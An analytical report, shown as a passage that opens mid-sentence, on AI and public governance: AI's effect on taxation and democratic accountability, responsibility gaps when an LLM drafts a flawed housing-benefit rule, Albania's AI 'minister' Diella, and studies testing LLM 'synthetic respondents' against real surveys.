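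AI would also work in the opposite direction, by making an old tax less important. A Dane who has paid income tax for forty years might keep attending meetings out of habit, or lose interest within a few years. Both experiments measured what citizens did or wanted to do, not whether officials then served them better.

### Pensioners, children and the power of a vote

Most rich countries spend heavily on people who produce little. They pay for the care, schooling and medicine of children and pensioners. In the housing calculation, a retired tenant does no extra work, so a purely selfish government would raise her benefit only if it thought refusing would cost it more than €2,400. Governments often act as if refusing pensioners would cost them more than that. Rachel Reeves, the British finance minister, restricted a winter heating payment to poorer pensioners less than four weeks after she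 took office. Ten months later, in *The pensioners who decide government policy*, Elledge (2025) expected this to become her first big U-turn, and the government announced one the following month.

This case shows that pensioners can win, but one case can't show that they usually do. An article in The Political Quarterly calls the British evidence for an economy run in the interests of the old "rather mixed". The objection still succeeds, because it depends only on people without jobs being able to keep political influence, and they can, since their votes count the same as workers' votes.

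Defenders of the theory can answer that pensioners have allies whom the state needs. Workers support pensions because they have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves. Children will pay taxes one day, and their parents already do. People too disabled ever to work are harder for the theory to explain, since nobody expects a return from them, but they too rely on the votes and sympathy of a working majority. The treatment of these groups therefore doesn't show how a government would behave if almost nobody's work mattered to it.

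Losing work could also make people more politically active. *What is Work For?* (2026) reviews theories which predict that workers who lose out to technology will demand more public spending and support parties that favour redistribution. In a democracy where half the voters had lost their jobs to AI, a party that ignored them would have trouble winning. Kulveit and colleagues would have to reply that election results depend on people being able to enforce them. A government that loses an election leaves office partly because soldiers, officials and taxpayers would stop cooperating if it stayed, while machines in their place would keep working. This makes automating the army and police more dangerous to democracy than automating offices, since a country whose soldiers would still refuse to back a coup can lose many clerical jobs and keep its elections meaningful.

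Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that good institutions can withstand a windfall. That is encouraging for other democracies that may become rich from AI. But Norway still taxes its people's wages and spending, and it needs them to run its hospitals, schools and army, so its example doesn't show what happens when a state can do without its people.

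### Whether people would let it happen

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that scenarios of this kind leave out politics. Kulveit and colleagues describe many ways one loss of influence leads to another, but hardly any ways people notice and push back. Jedlička thinks that strikes, protest movements, new laws and dislike of AI would redirect the process, and perhaps reverse it in some countries. How people interpret AI matters as well as what it does, just as a rumour can cause a run on a sound bank. He expects serious social conflict well before machines could replace most workers.

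Kulveit and colleagues did consider whether people would notice and organise. They answered that companies growing rich from AI could use their money to influence laws and public opinion, which would make organising harder. That is a reason to expect resistance to be difficult, but it doesn't establish whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička's historical examples don't establish this either. They show that people have shaped technologies, but he offers them as illustrations, not as estimates of how often resistance succeeds.

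Together, the two positions imply that the timing of opposition matters. A strike by nurses, for example, works as long as hospitals need nurses. If opposition comes early, as Jedlička expects, people will still have the means of pressure that Kulveit and colleagues expect them to lose.

Formal models don't yet settle whether a state that needs its citizens less will serve them less. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) defines an index in which economic power moves from workers to the owners of AI at an accelerating rate. But the index measures only economic power, not a government's willingness to serve people who have lost it.

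### Taxing AI before governments depend on it

Present governments are a long way from this scenario, and none depends on taxes from AI. Irwin and colleagues describe taxes on labour as the largest source of government revenue. According to Kulveit and colleagues, labour's share of American national income has stayed near 60% for over a century.

Irwin and colleagues borrow a formula from the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most that a government could raise from taxes on labour, as a share of national income:

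maximum labour tax revenue = L / (1 + ε × L)

L is labour's share of income, and ε reflects how strongly people cut back their taxable work when taxes rise. If ε is 0.5, the maximum governments can collect is 46% of national income when labour receives 60%, 26% when it receives 30%, and just under 10% when it receives 10%. Governments collect less than the maximum today, so they could keep relying on workers despite a considerable fall in wages, but only by taxing those wages at higher rates.

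Irwin and colleagues propose research on a token tax to replace the lost revenue. Tokens are the small pieces of text that an LLM reads and writes, and suppliers commonly charge by the token. At a 10% rate, a supplier would owe the government 10 cents for every $1 it billed. The cloud company that runs the model would check the supplier's count from outside, apply a standard rate if that failed, and inspect the system's inner workings as a last resort. The money would go to the country where people use the model, even if the supplier had moved its profits to a tax haven. Irwin and colleagues want governments to pass such a tax soon, while they still need their citizens' support.

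The proposal has practical problems, some of them noted in the proposal itself. The same sentence can take more tokens in one language than in another, so a flat rate per token would tax some languages more heavily. Companies could run models on their own machines, where no cloud company would count the tokens. Countries that host the main AI companies might block the tax.

A more basic problem is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumers and exempt AI services that one business sells to another. The exemption protects investment, but it leaves untaxed the replacement of workers that is expected to reduce tax revenue. If an insurer replaced 500 clerks with an LLM, it would pay no token tax on the work they used to do, and the treasury would lose the tax on their wages.

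*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) suggests a value-added tax on AI services, with rebates to share the gains. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares many such policies across scenarios ranging from one in which AI is only a tool to one in which it does all essential work. These taxes could keep tenants housed, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution may make people more dependent on the state just as the state needs them less. They expect limits on AI's influence, including taxes, to be mostly stopgaps. *Superintelligence Strategy* goes further and looks for a way to give people bargaining power like that of workers who can refuse to work.

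Andersen and Ross argue that oil began to hold back democracy when governments took over profits that had gone to private companies. A successful tax on AI could carry a similar risk, because it would bring governments more of the money that now goes to private companies. But if wages collapsed, leaving that money with the companies would be no safer for tenants, because the ministry would have no money to pay them. How the tax is introduced may therefore matter as much as how much it raises. A legislature that still answers to working voters could give every resident a legal right to a share of the revenue and publish what happens to the rest. Paler's results suggest that this would keep people watching the government.

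## Theory: who answers for a decision that AI helped to make

Even a government with every reason to serve its tenants will make mistakes, and the people harmed by them need somebody to explain what went wrong and put it right. Suppose the housing ministry wants to shorten a benefit rule under which caseworkers leave disability allowances out of a family's income. An official asks an LLM to simplify the text, and its draft omits this exemption. A ministry lawyer reviews the draft, the minister signs it, and 8,000 families each lose €100 a month. The ministry takes five months to find and correct the error, by which time the families have lost €4 million in total.

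Two companies also contributed. A supplier sold the ministry the drafting tool, and a developer trained the LLM inside it.

| | Knew of the error? | Could have prevented it? | Can explain it? | Can be punished? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minister | No, her brief called the change a simplification | Yes, by asking for a list of everything the draft removed | Only the aim of the new rule | Yes, by parliament and voters |
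| Drafting official | No | Yes, by comparing the old and new texts | Only what he asked the model to do | Yes, by his employer |
| Reviewing lawyer | No | In principle, but she had fifteen minutes | Only what she checked | Yes, by her employer |
| Supplier | Only that its tool sometimes drops provisions | Yes, by building in a comparison or a warning | How it set up the tool | Up to the limit in its contract |
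| Developer | Only that LLMs sometimes leave things out | Could have made it less likely | How it trained the model, but not why this exemption went | Hardly, since it has no contract with the ministry |

A tenants' lawyer won't find any one party that knew of the error, could have prevented it, can explain it and can be punished.

### Many hands

This is the problem of many hands that Bovens raised, and it is much older than LLMs. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, rejected the two usual answers. One is to treat the minister as if she had struck out the exemption herself, and the other is to blame the whole ministry, including people who never saw the rule. He thought both distort what responsibility means.

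Like Bovens, Thompson preferred to judge each person separately, by whether their conduct helped to cause the harm and whether they acted willingly. Officials have excuses on both points. The official who wrote the draft can say that the lawyer should have caught the mistake. The lawyer can say that she didn't know about it and that her manager gave her no time to find out. Thompson wanted democracies to work out when such excuses remove blame and when they only reduce it.

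The drafting official's excuse is poor, because ordinary software would have shown him every deleted sentence in two minutes. The lawyer's excuse is better, and it points to the manager who set her workload. He isn't in the table, and an inquiry that starts from the names on the file could easily miss him.

The LLM makes ignorance a more common excuse. An official who had cut the exemption by hand would have known he was doing it and could have told a tribunal why. In this case, everyone involved can honestly say they didn't know it had been cut.

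### The responsibility gap

A stronger claim is that sometimes nobody is to blame. Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we traditionally hold a machine's maker or operator responsible for what it does, and that learning machines undermine this practice. Their behaviour comes from training, so in principle neither the maker nor the operator can predict it, and neither can fairly be held responsible for it, morally or legally. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or live with harms that traditional concepts of responsibility don't cover.

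The housing case fits his premise about prediction, because nobody could have said which provision the LLM would drop. But people could have predicted that it would drop something. Suppose the old rule has 200 provisions and the model leaves out each one with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one goes missing is

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

A ministry that uses a tool with those odds of leaving something out, and doesn't compare the texts, can't claim that the omission was unforeseeable, because it could foresee the risk without knowing what the tool would omit.

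Matthias's argument applies better to software that acts before anybody has read its output, such as a system that stops payments overnight because of a pattern its engineers had never seen. Even there, somebody chose to let it act unchecked, so the gap covers only harm of a kind that nobody had reason to expect. New technology does cause such harm, but once a failure is known, a ministry can no longer claim that it was unexpected.

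### The moral crumple zone

In practice, blame seldom stays unassigned for long. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Elish described accidents with automated systems in which the nearest human takes the blame for something they barely controlled. She called this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, because the blame that person takes protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

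One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft. Much of the public discussion focused on the pilots' mistakes, although years of flying with automation had given them little practice at flying the plane by hand in such conditions.

In the housing ministry, the reviewing lawyer is the most likely crumple zone. She signed the form certifying human review. She had thirty drafts to clear that day, with fifteen minutes for each, and comparing 200 provisions properly by hand would have taken about five hours. If the ministry announces "human error in the legal review" and disciplines her, her successor will get the same fifteen minutes and the next exemption will be lost too.

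A crumple zone and a responsibility gap can therefore occur together. If nobody clearly deserves the blame, an organisation under pressure has more reason to blame someone convenient. Still, Elish worked from a small number of well-known accidents, which can't show how often this happens. Some reviewers are also rightly blamed. A lawyer who had a whole day to review the draft and approved it unread would deserve a reprimand.

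### What a ministry can settle in advance

Several philosophers deny that learning machines create a worrying responsibility gap. Johannes Himmelreich argued in 2019 that commanders control whether autonomous weapons inflict harm, so being in command can be enough to make them responsible. Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that responsibility takes several forms, so where blame would be unfair, people can still demand an answer or ask somebody to make amends. In 2022, Peter Königs asked those who believe in responsibility gaps to specify when they occur and why they would be so bad.

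These arguments concern moral responsibility more than administration, but they support the practical step of deciding who will answer for errors before any occur. The ministry could promise to repay any family within thirty days, whoever was at fault. It could put one director in charge of the drafting tool, with a duty to explain its errors to a parliamentary committee and the power to switch it off. It could make the supplier pay part of the cost of any error. In *Designing Responsibility*, Thompson (2017) returned to many hands as a problem of design in complex organisations. In *From coder to creator*, Matthias (2009) proposed five criteria for a purely legal responsibility, which would avoid disputes about whether a machine has a mind.

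Under such an arrangement, each family gets its €500 back without first having to prove whose fault the error was. Parliament also has somebody to question, which is much of what Bovens's account of accountability requires.

Naming a responsible director works less well for explanation. She can have a duty to explain why the exemption disappeared but be unable to do so without the stored request, the draft and the model version. Payment may not lead anyone to learn from the mistake either. If the ministry repays the €4 million from taxes, no official loses anything, and if the contract limits the supplier's liability to a yearly fee of €200,000, the supplier bears at most 5% of the loss. Worse, if the director can't see the supplier's test results or stop the tool, the ministry has deliberately made her a crumple zone, someone who takes the blame for a system she can't control.

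Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) split the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability, and people's active responsibility to prevent harm. This explains why the two sides of the dispute often argue about different gaps. Assigning duties in advance can do a lot to close the last two, provided that the people assigned them also get the information and power they need, but it can't make anyone culpable who isn't. For a family that has missed its rent, repayment and a corrected rule are probably worth more than finding someone to blame, so the critics are right about the part that matters most to tenants.

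### Whether good results are enough

Now suppose the software makes no mistakes. The ministry replaces the written formula with a model that predicts how much help each family needs. Hardship among tenants falls by a fifth, but nobody can state the rule that sets the payments.

John Danaher argued in 2016 that such a system can lack legitimacy even when its results are good. He called government of this kind algocracy. His argument runs roughly as follows:

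1. A public decision procedure is legitimate only if the people it affects can take part in it and understand it.
2. Some algorithmic systems are too opaque for people to do either.
3. Relying on these systems therefore threatens the legitimacy of public decisions.

Danaher distinguished this problem from the complaint that governments collect and use data in secret. Openness would end the secrecy, but even if a ministry published every number in its model, tenants would still not understand why one family gets €560 and its neighbour €520. He also doubted that the obvious remedies, such as human review of the system's decisions, would be enough.

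The argument depends on how much understanding its first premise requires. Hardly any tenant understands the existing benefit formula, and nobody takes that alone as proof that the payments are illegitimate. But a welfare adviser can work through the formula by hand and find the mistake in a client's payment. A reasonable version of the premise would require only that people outside the ministry can understand and challenge the system on the tenants' behalf. The written rule meets that requirement despite its error, but the predictive model won't until somebody finds a reliable way to explain its payments.

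The philosopher Seth Lazar derives a similar demand from the nature of public power. He calls computational systems "Automatic Authorities" when they exercise power over people by determining what they may know, what they may have and what their options are. *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* argues that new or stronger power over people must generally be legitimate and properly authorised, and that this depends on publicity, meaning that reasonably competent members of the community must be able to determine that those in power are using it legitimately and with proper authority. The powerful must therefore explain their decisions, including the computational tools they used.

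On this view the ministry owes an explanation to the public as well as to the family that lost money. A letter saying "your disability allowance counts as income" correctly explains one family's payment and may help the family appeal. But it doesn't show that 8,000 other families received the same letter or that parliament never agreed to the change, which a forum needs to know to judge the rule.

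Lazar's requirement is much easier to meet when an LLM drafts a rule than when a model scores claims. The rule is a public text, and citizens can judge whether it is fair without knowing anything about the model that wrote it. When a model scores claims, the rule is inside the model, so explaining the decision means explaining the model too. The ministry would still have to disclose that an LLM drafted the rule, because tenants who know this will look for missing exemptions.

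### Whether a model can supply an official's reasons

An explanation helps only if it gives the real reason for the decision. Suppose a journalist asks why disability allowances now count as income. The minister has never thought about it, so her office asks the LLM for a justification. It writes an elegant paragraph about treating all forms of income alike, which she reads out in parliament. An omission that nobody chose now has a principle to justify it, so the families will find it harder to get it reversed.

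A reason is a minister's own if it influenced her decision, whoever wrote it down. Civil servants have always drafted ministers' reasons, and a minister who wants to help large families can let anybody, or any AI model, put that reason into good prose. One can test whether a reason is hers by asking what she would have done if somebody had refuted it before she signed. If she would have signed anyway, she was acting on something else.

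The paragraph about equal treatment fails this test because it didn't exist when she signed. If she later reads the argument, finds it convincing and decides to keep the rule, it becomes her reason for keeping the rule from then on, but not her reason for having made the change.

Even without software, people invent reasons for decisions they have already made, often sincerely. An LLM makes this easier, and it can justify the opposite policy just as fluently, so parliament cannot tell from the quality of a justification how the minister decided. A ministry could reduce the problem by having officials write and date three or four lines of their own reasons before they ask a model for a full text. An official could generate that note too, but a tribunal could still compare it with the reasons the ministry gives later.

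### Diella, Albania's AI "minister"

Albania gave these theories an unusual test in September 2025, when its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced an AI cabinet member called Diella. According to reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, he said Diella would manage and award all public tenders and make them "100%" free of corruption, but the government disclosed nothing about how humans would supervise it. Rama later argued, in an interview quoted in Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026), that technology has no friends, doesn't accept coffee and isn't afraid of reprisals. This is a serious argument in a small country where officials and bidders are often related. But Diella can't fear parliament or a court either, so the humans behind it have to face the consequences of its decisions.

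The government's website presents Diella as Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence, as JavaNews' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim* shows, but the president's two decrees of September 2025 made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down these passages, and the court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. It published its reasons a month later, and *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) reports them in detail. The court described Diella as an AI platform without legal personality or the capacity to act independently, and found that the decrees had not made it a member of the cabinet.

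The court did not rule on whether presenting software as a minister is constitutional. It held that the passages concerned one person, the prime minister, and set no general rules that it could review in this kind of case. It also held that the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute over the powers of state bodies. ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* therefore stressed that the ruling did not confirm the appointment as constitutional. Two judges dissented because they wanted to rule on the substance, and argued that a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility.

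Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the state's website for public services, and most of what the government reports about its work still concerns that job. By September 2025, the government had counted 972,000 interactions and 36,000 documents with Diella's digital seal. *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara* reproduces a video message from November 2026 that gives totals of more than 3 million interactions and 160,000 documents. A new version, 4.0, lets people ask for a service in ordinary language and handles about 20,000 interactions a day. These are the government's own figures, and they measure use, not how often people got the right document.

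A year after Diella's appointment, the role of awarding tenders was still in development, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The video message, which promotes a reform to centralise public purchasing, describes Diella's task as helping to transform procurement, a much smaller role than the promised one of awarding every contract.

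The court's general answer is close to that of the philosophers who deny the responsibility gap. Using a technological tool can't create or transfer a public power, so responsibility always stays with the body or official given that power by law. Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) adds that, according to the court, institutions can't use technology as an excuse to avoid accountability. They must keep a system under human supervision and be able to suspend it if somebody might have manipulated its data.

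This settles the principle, but a company that loses a tender would still need to know which official to challenge, and that official would need to be able to explain the software's analysis. ABC Color reported in September 2026 that nobody had been named as legally liable for Diella's decisions. Many people and organisations would also be involved. The National Agency for Information Society built the system with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI (Pérez, 2026, *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*), and each contracting authority would have its own staff.

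The agency itself is part of a criminal investigation. The Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project (OCCRP), a network of investigative journalists, reports that Albania's anti-corruption prosecutors suspect the agency's director and deputy director of rigging tenders for a criminal group. Diella's own development is not among the suspect contracts, and no court has convicted anybody. But the people who control a system's data can favour a bidder even if the software cannot be bribed. In August 2025, a technology entrepreneur whose company had complained about more than a dozen of the agency's tenders said that men abducted him and threatened to kill him unless he withdrew the complaints. Prosecutors suspect the same group. If they are right, the procedure for correcting bad tenders was failing because of intimidation, which better analysis of bids would not have prevented.

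The actor Anila Bisha has also suffered from Diella, though she doesn't control it. She agreed to lend her face and voice to the assistant on e-Albania but says she never agreed to a ministerial role. People now call her Diella in the street, and she reports online harassment. She isn't an operator, so Elish's term fits her only loosely, yet she has taken some of the hostility meant for a government project. Software without legal personality can't be a defendant, and Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports that she is suing the Council of Ministers and a state-owned company for €1 million in compensation. By March 2026 the administrative court in Tirana had refused to suspend Diella immediately but allowed Bisha's case to go ahead.

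As of November 2026, Diella still answers citizens on e-Albania, and the opposition's constitutional challenge is over. According to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), the prime minister said at the United Nations in September that his government had created Diella to make services more accessible and the state more accountable. The usage figures give the claim about access some support. To support the claim about accountability, the government would have to publish who supervises the system and who decides when its analysis of a bid is wrong, preferably before it has any part in awarding a contract.

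## Tests of whether AI can stand in for citizens' opinions

A housing ministry that wants to know what tenants think of a new rent formula can survey them, but few people respond any more. *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026) reports that only 0.5% to 2% of people in the United States complete an interview when a pollster calls or texts. Some companies therefore offer a substitute. They instruct an LLM to answer as a person of a given description would, and repeat this for hundreds or thousands of descriptions. Each imitation is a synthetic respondent, and researchers often call a group of them a silicon sample.

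*Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) lists estimating opinion, market research and testing draft questionnaires among the current uses. Testing a questionnaire this way does little harm, because real people still answer the final version. A government that relies on synthetic opinion estimates acts on views that no citizen has expressed, whereas an AI summary of consultation replies at least starts from what people wrote.

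### How researchers make and check synthetic respondents

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Researchers choose the people to imitate, often from a census or an earlier survey, so that ages, incomes and regions match the population.
2. They put each person's traits into a request to the LLM, for example that she is 67, widowed and rents a flat in the capital.
3. They add a survey question with its permitted answers. The model picks one answer or estimates how likely this person is to give each of them.
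4. They weight the results so that every group counts in proportion to its size.
5. They compare the percentages with those from a survey that put the same question to real people.

Tests usually compare real and synthetic answers by their average error. Suppose 50% of real tenants support a formula, 30% oppose it and 20% don't know, while the synthetic figures are 58%, 37% and 5%. The differences are 8, 7 and 15 points, so the average error is 10 points.

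This measure treats the human survey as the truth, although human surveys also have errors. It also ignores how answers combine within one person. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (2026) shows that a silicon sample can match the percentages on every question while its simulated respondents' full sets of answers look unlike those of real people. This matters when a ministry wants to know how many tenants both skip meals and care for a sick parent.

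### An early success and an early challenge

In 2023 Lisa Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3, an early LLM, descriptions of real participants in a long-running American election survey. *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.90 to 0.94 between GPT-3's answers and the human ones, where 1 would be a perfect match. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits this study with launching the idea of the silicon sample.

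James Bisbee and colleagues challenged it a year later. They had ChatGPT imitate 7,530 participants in the same election survey and rate social and political groups from 0 to 100. The average ratings came close to the real ones, but the synthetic answers varied less. In 48% of cases, the synthetic estimate of how a trait such as age or party related to the ratings differed significantly from the human one, and about a third of those estimates pointed in the opposite direction. An analyst could have concluded that older people were warmer towards a group when they were cooler. The same request produced different results in April and July 2023 because the model had changed.

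Shor, Kennedy and Austin (2026) complain in *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes?* that later researchers mostly cited Bisbee's work as proof that LLMs get the overall figures right. Both readings have some basis. Close averages are useful to a newspaper that wants one national figure, but a ministry usually needs to know which tenants are in trouble.

### Verasight's attempt to build the best version

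Morris, Leff and Enns, the last of whom is the political scientist who reanalysed Gilens's data on whose preferences American policy follows, did their study for Verasight. The company sells surveys of real people and would lose business if synthetic surveys worked. That interest is a reason for caution, but the team published its full prompt and the error for every question, and it reported successes as well as failures.

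In its first study, a small model given simple descriptions missed President Trump's approval rating by about four points. On a less familiar question, whether to limit local zoning rules to allow more homes, the model got the most popular answer wrong and produced almost no "don't know" replies. A third study covered 52 questions, most on subjects outside politics such as health care and education, and had an average error of 14.5 points.

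In the fourth study, published in June 2026, the team tried to give the idea its best chance. It drew 1,000 adult citizens from anonymous census records and added facts about their neighbourhoods. Census records don't contain political views, so the team trained statistical models on about 15,000 earlier Verasight interviews to predict each person's party, ideology, past vote, personal finances and news source. GPT-5.4 then received each profile and estimated how likely that person was to give each possible answer to 16 questions. The team weighted these estimates to match the population and compared them with real answers from the 15,000 interviews.

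The average error was 6.6 points, but it varied widely between questions.

| Question | Average error, in points |
|---|---|
| Which party they would vote for in elections to Congress | 1.8 |
| Approval of President Trump | 2.1 |
| Whether the military operation in Iran is a good use of money | 4.6 |
| Approval of new tariffs | 5.3 |
| Statehood for Washington, DC | 8.8 |
| A choice between tax cuts and social spending | 11.0 |
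| How much they had heard about a US strike in Venezuela | 12.8 |

Morris and colleagues attribute the pattern to how strongly party loyalty determines the answer. Party, ideology and past vote account for over 95% of the variation in presidential approval, and an LLM has been trained on thousands of polls about it. The strike in Venezuela and the Iran operation both took place after the model was trained, but the error was much smaller for Iran. The model seems to handle recent events better when people judge them along party lines than when the question is whether people noticed them at all.

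Results for groups were worse. The average error was 13.8 points among Democrats, 11.7 among Republicans and 10.4 among independents. The model put Democrats too far right and Republicans too far left, so the errors partly cancelled out in the national figure.

The method also relied on more human input than its name suggests. The political traits and some of the weights came from real interviews. The prompt specified how often people should answer "don't know", with a range of 18% to 35% for unfamiliar policy questions. A user with less survey data and experience would probably get worse results.

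### Why simulating more people doesn't help

A survey has two kinds of error. Sampling error arises because a random sample differs from the population by chance, and it shrinks as the sample grows. At the usual 95% level, the margin of error on an evenly divided question is

margin = 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / n)

where n is the number of people interviewed. It falls from about 4.4 points with 500 people to 1.4 points with 5,000.

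When Verasight went from 500 to 5,000 synthetic respondents, the average error fell only from 6.8 to 6.7 points. Most of the error was model error, meaning that the LLM or the profiles were wrong in a consistent direction, and each additional respondent repeats that mistake. With real people, the same increase would reduce the average error due to chance from about 1.8 points to 0.6. These averages differ slightly from a poll's margin of error, which describes the range that chance errors rarely exceed.

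This makes a large silicon sample misleading to officials who have learned to trust large surveys. A ministry could simulate every tenant in the country and calculate a margin of error close to zero for an estimate that was off by ten percentage points.

Other changes didn't remove the error either. Having the model reason about each person before answering helped most, cutting the error from about 8.0 to 6.7 points. Combining GPT and Claude models did no better than using GPT alone. Giving the model a briefing on current news made most answers worse, because the model applied the national picture in the briefing to every individual.

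### An independent test with nearly 300 questions

The Pew Research Center, a large American research institute, runs its own panel of randomly chosen adults and has no connection with Verasight's product. For *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* (2026), it took three real surveys from early 2026 and built a "digital twin" of each participant, a synthetic respondent with that person's traits.

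The descriptions were unusually detailed. According to Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026), they included income, religion, county, past votes and 71 answers from an earlier survey on matters such as whether most people can be trusted. A second LLM added comments on each person from the viewpoint of a social scientist. Claude Opus 4.6 then answered the questions one at a time, with access to its earlier answers. Across nearly 300 questions, the average error was 12 points, and the error exceeded 15 points on about 28% of them.

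| Question | Real people | Digital twins |
|---|---|---|
| Approve of President Trump's performance, April 2026 | 34% | 46% |
| Accept that immigration officers cover their faces | 38% | 17% |
| Have heard a lot about data centres | 25% | 3% |
| Know what the First Amendment guarantees | 52% | 98% |
| Republicans with a favourable view of Israel | 58% | 95% |
| Want abortion illegal in all cases | 11% | 0% |

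The twins put support for legal abortion at 62%, close to the real 60%, but this total hid a wrong distribution. Most people with absolute views were placed in the milder categories. According to Pew Research Center's *How well synthetic polls capture the diversity of public opinion* (2026), 47% of questions had at least one answer that no twin chose, which never happened in the human surveys.

The results also depended on which company's model was used. Pew Research Center's *How synthetic polling results change based on the AI model* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 estimated that 70% of the public were dissatisfied with the state of the country, close to the true figure of 69%, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1 estimated 100%. A ministry that switched from Claude to GPT-5.1 would see its estimate of dissatisfaction rise by 30 points even if no citizen had changed their mind.

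Pew's findings conflict with Verasight's on presidential approval. Verasight's AI estimate came within 2.1 points of the real figure, while Pew's missed by 12. The two tests used different models and profiles, and also different survey benchmarks. Verasight's real figure pools interviews from May 2025 to March 2026, whereas Pew compared each result with a survey from the same period, which is a harder test and closer to what a government needs.

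The second conflict is about party. Verasight's simulated partisans were too moderate, while Pew's simulated Republicans were too uniform. The way the answers were collected may explain much of this, because Pew's twins picked answers and Verasight's model reported chances. Suppose 100 Republicans share a profile and each has a 70% chance of approving of a policy. Reporting the chance gives 70% approval, but picking the likelier answer for each person gives 100%. Verasight also had to guess who belonged to which party, which would blur the difference between the parties.

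### More favourable results, and a less favourable draft

An LLM may predict public opinion better if it doesn't imitate individuals. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of using GPT-4o-mini on 84 policy questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans. They divided the public into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender. For each group, they first had the model answer each question 20 times as a single member. Then they asked it what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

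Asking for percentages matched better in 77% of the 1,680 comparisons and cost far less. Imitating individuals often produced the same answer all 20 times, so the results showed no disagreement within the group. Pew acknowledges that direct estimates are generally more accurate, but chose twins to see where and how a model fails.

Gong and colleagues could also predict part of the error in advance from the wording of a question and the group concerned. A ministry could then use the model where it is probably accurate and interview people elsewhere. But the questions came from 2022 and the model's training ran until October 2023, so its training data may have included published results. The team tested its error predictions on questions held back from the same survey, which can't show whether they would work for an event nobody foresaw. Gong and colleagues expect LLMs to add to human surveys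 more than replace them.

Shor and colleagues reached a much more negative conclusion. They compared many LLMs (18 according to the abstract, about 30 in the tables) with over 17,000 participants in a 2021 survey on 30 policy issues. The best model's estimates of support were off by about 8 points on average. Among Republicans, the median error ranged from 19 to 34 points across models.

Their paper is an unfinished draft with empty sections, and not all of its claims fit its figures. It says that LLMs do much worse for rare groups such as Black Republicans. But GPT-3.5, the model it uses to show this, was off by an average of 27 points for Black Republicans and 29 for white Republicans, so party seems to matter more than rarity. The draft also reports that presenting the same facts about people in a different order moved support for a policy by as much as 20 points. This is alarming, but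 it comes from only 200 profiles and an old model, GPT-3.5. Some of the movement would have occurred without the reordering, since an LLM can answer the same request differently each time.

### Correcting the model with a small human sample

Researchers can also use real answers to measure the model's error and subtract it. Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced a general method of this kind in 2023, called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

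corrected share = synthetic share for everybody + (real share in a small sample − synthetic share in that sample)

Suppose a model simulates the answers of 20,000 tenants, and 60% of the simulated answers support the new rent formula. The ministry then interviews 500 of the real tenants, chosen at random, and finds 45% in favour, compared with 62% in the simulated answers for the same 500. The corrected estimate is 60 + (45 − 62) = 43%. This correction removes the model's bias, provided the 500 who answer are typical of the rest.

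How much the model adds depends on how well it predicts individuals. In the best case, n interviews become worth about

n / (1 − r²)

interviews, where r is the correlation between people's real answers and the synthetic ones. Shor and colleagues found an average correlation of about 0.41 for the large commercial models. At that level, 500 interviews are worth about 600. A correlation of 0.8 would make them worth nearly 1,400. So the method is sound, but with present correlations the ministry would still get most of its information from the 500 tenants. It also can't know the correlation for a new question until some of them have answered.

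### Errors where a ministry most needs an answer

Officials rarely commission a survey on presidential approval, because newspapers publish the figure for free. They pay for a survey when something has changed or when nobody has asked the question before. Verasight's method did worst on those questions and was most accurate on the ones officials have little need to ask.

Synthetic respondents can also be inaccurate on questions that pollsters have asked before. More than 120 of Pew's questions had appeared in earlier surveys, and Pew Research Center's *Synthetic surveys and ‘timely and topical’ questions* (2026) reports that the average error on these was also 12 points. A ministry therefore can't avoid such errors by using synthetic respondents only for familiar subjects.

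A government must notice changes in public opinion to respond to them, and the twins failed badly to track them. Approval of President Trump fell from 47% in early 2025 to 37% in January 2026 and 34% in April, but the twins' figure was 46% in both months of 2026. A government that relied on the twins would have missed a year of growing discontent, most of it among the president's own supporters.

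The twins' answers also showed too much knowledge. When the survey offered "not sure" as an option, real people chose it about four times as often as Pew's twins did. A housing ministry that asked synthetic tenants whether they knew about their right to appeal might find that nearly all of them did, and cancel a leaflet that real tenants needed. The twins also somewhat overstated worry about the cost of health care and consumer goods, and greatly understated worry about electricity prices. A budget based on those figures would have misdirected relief.

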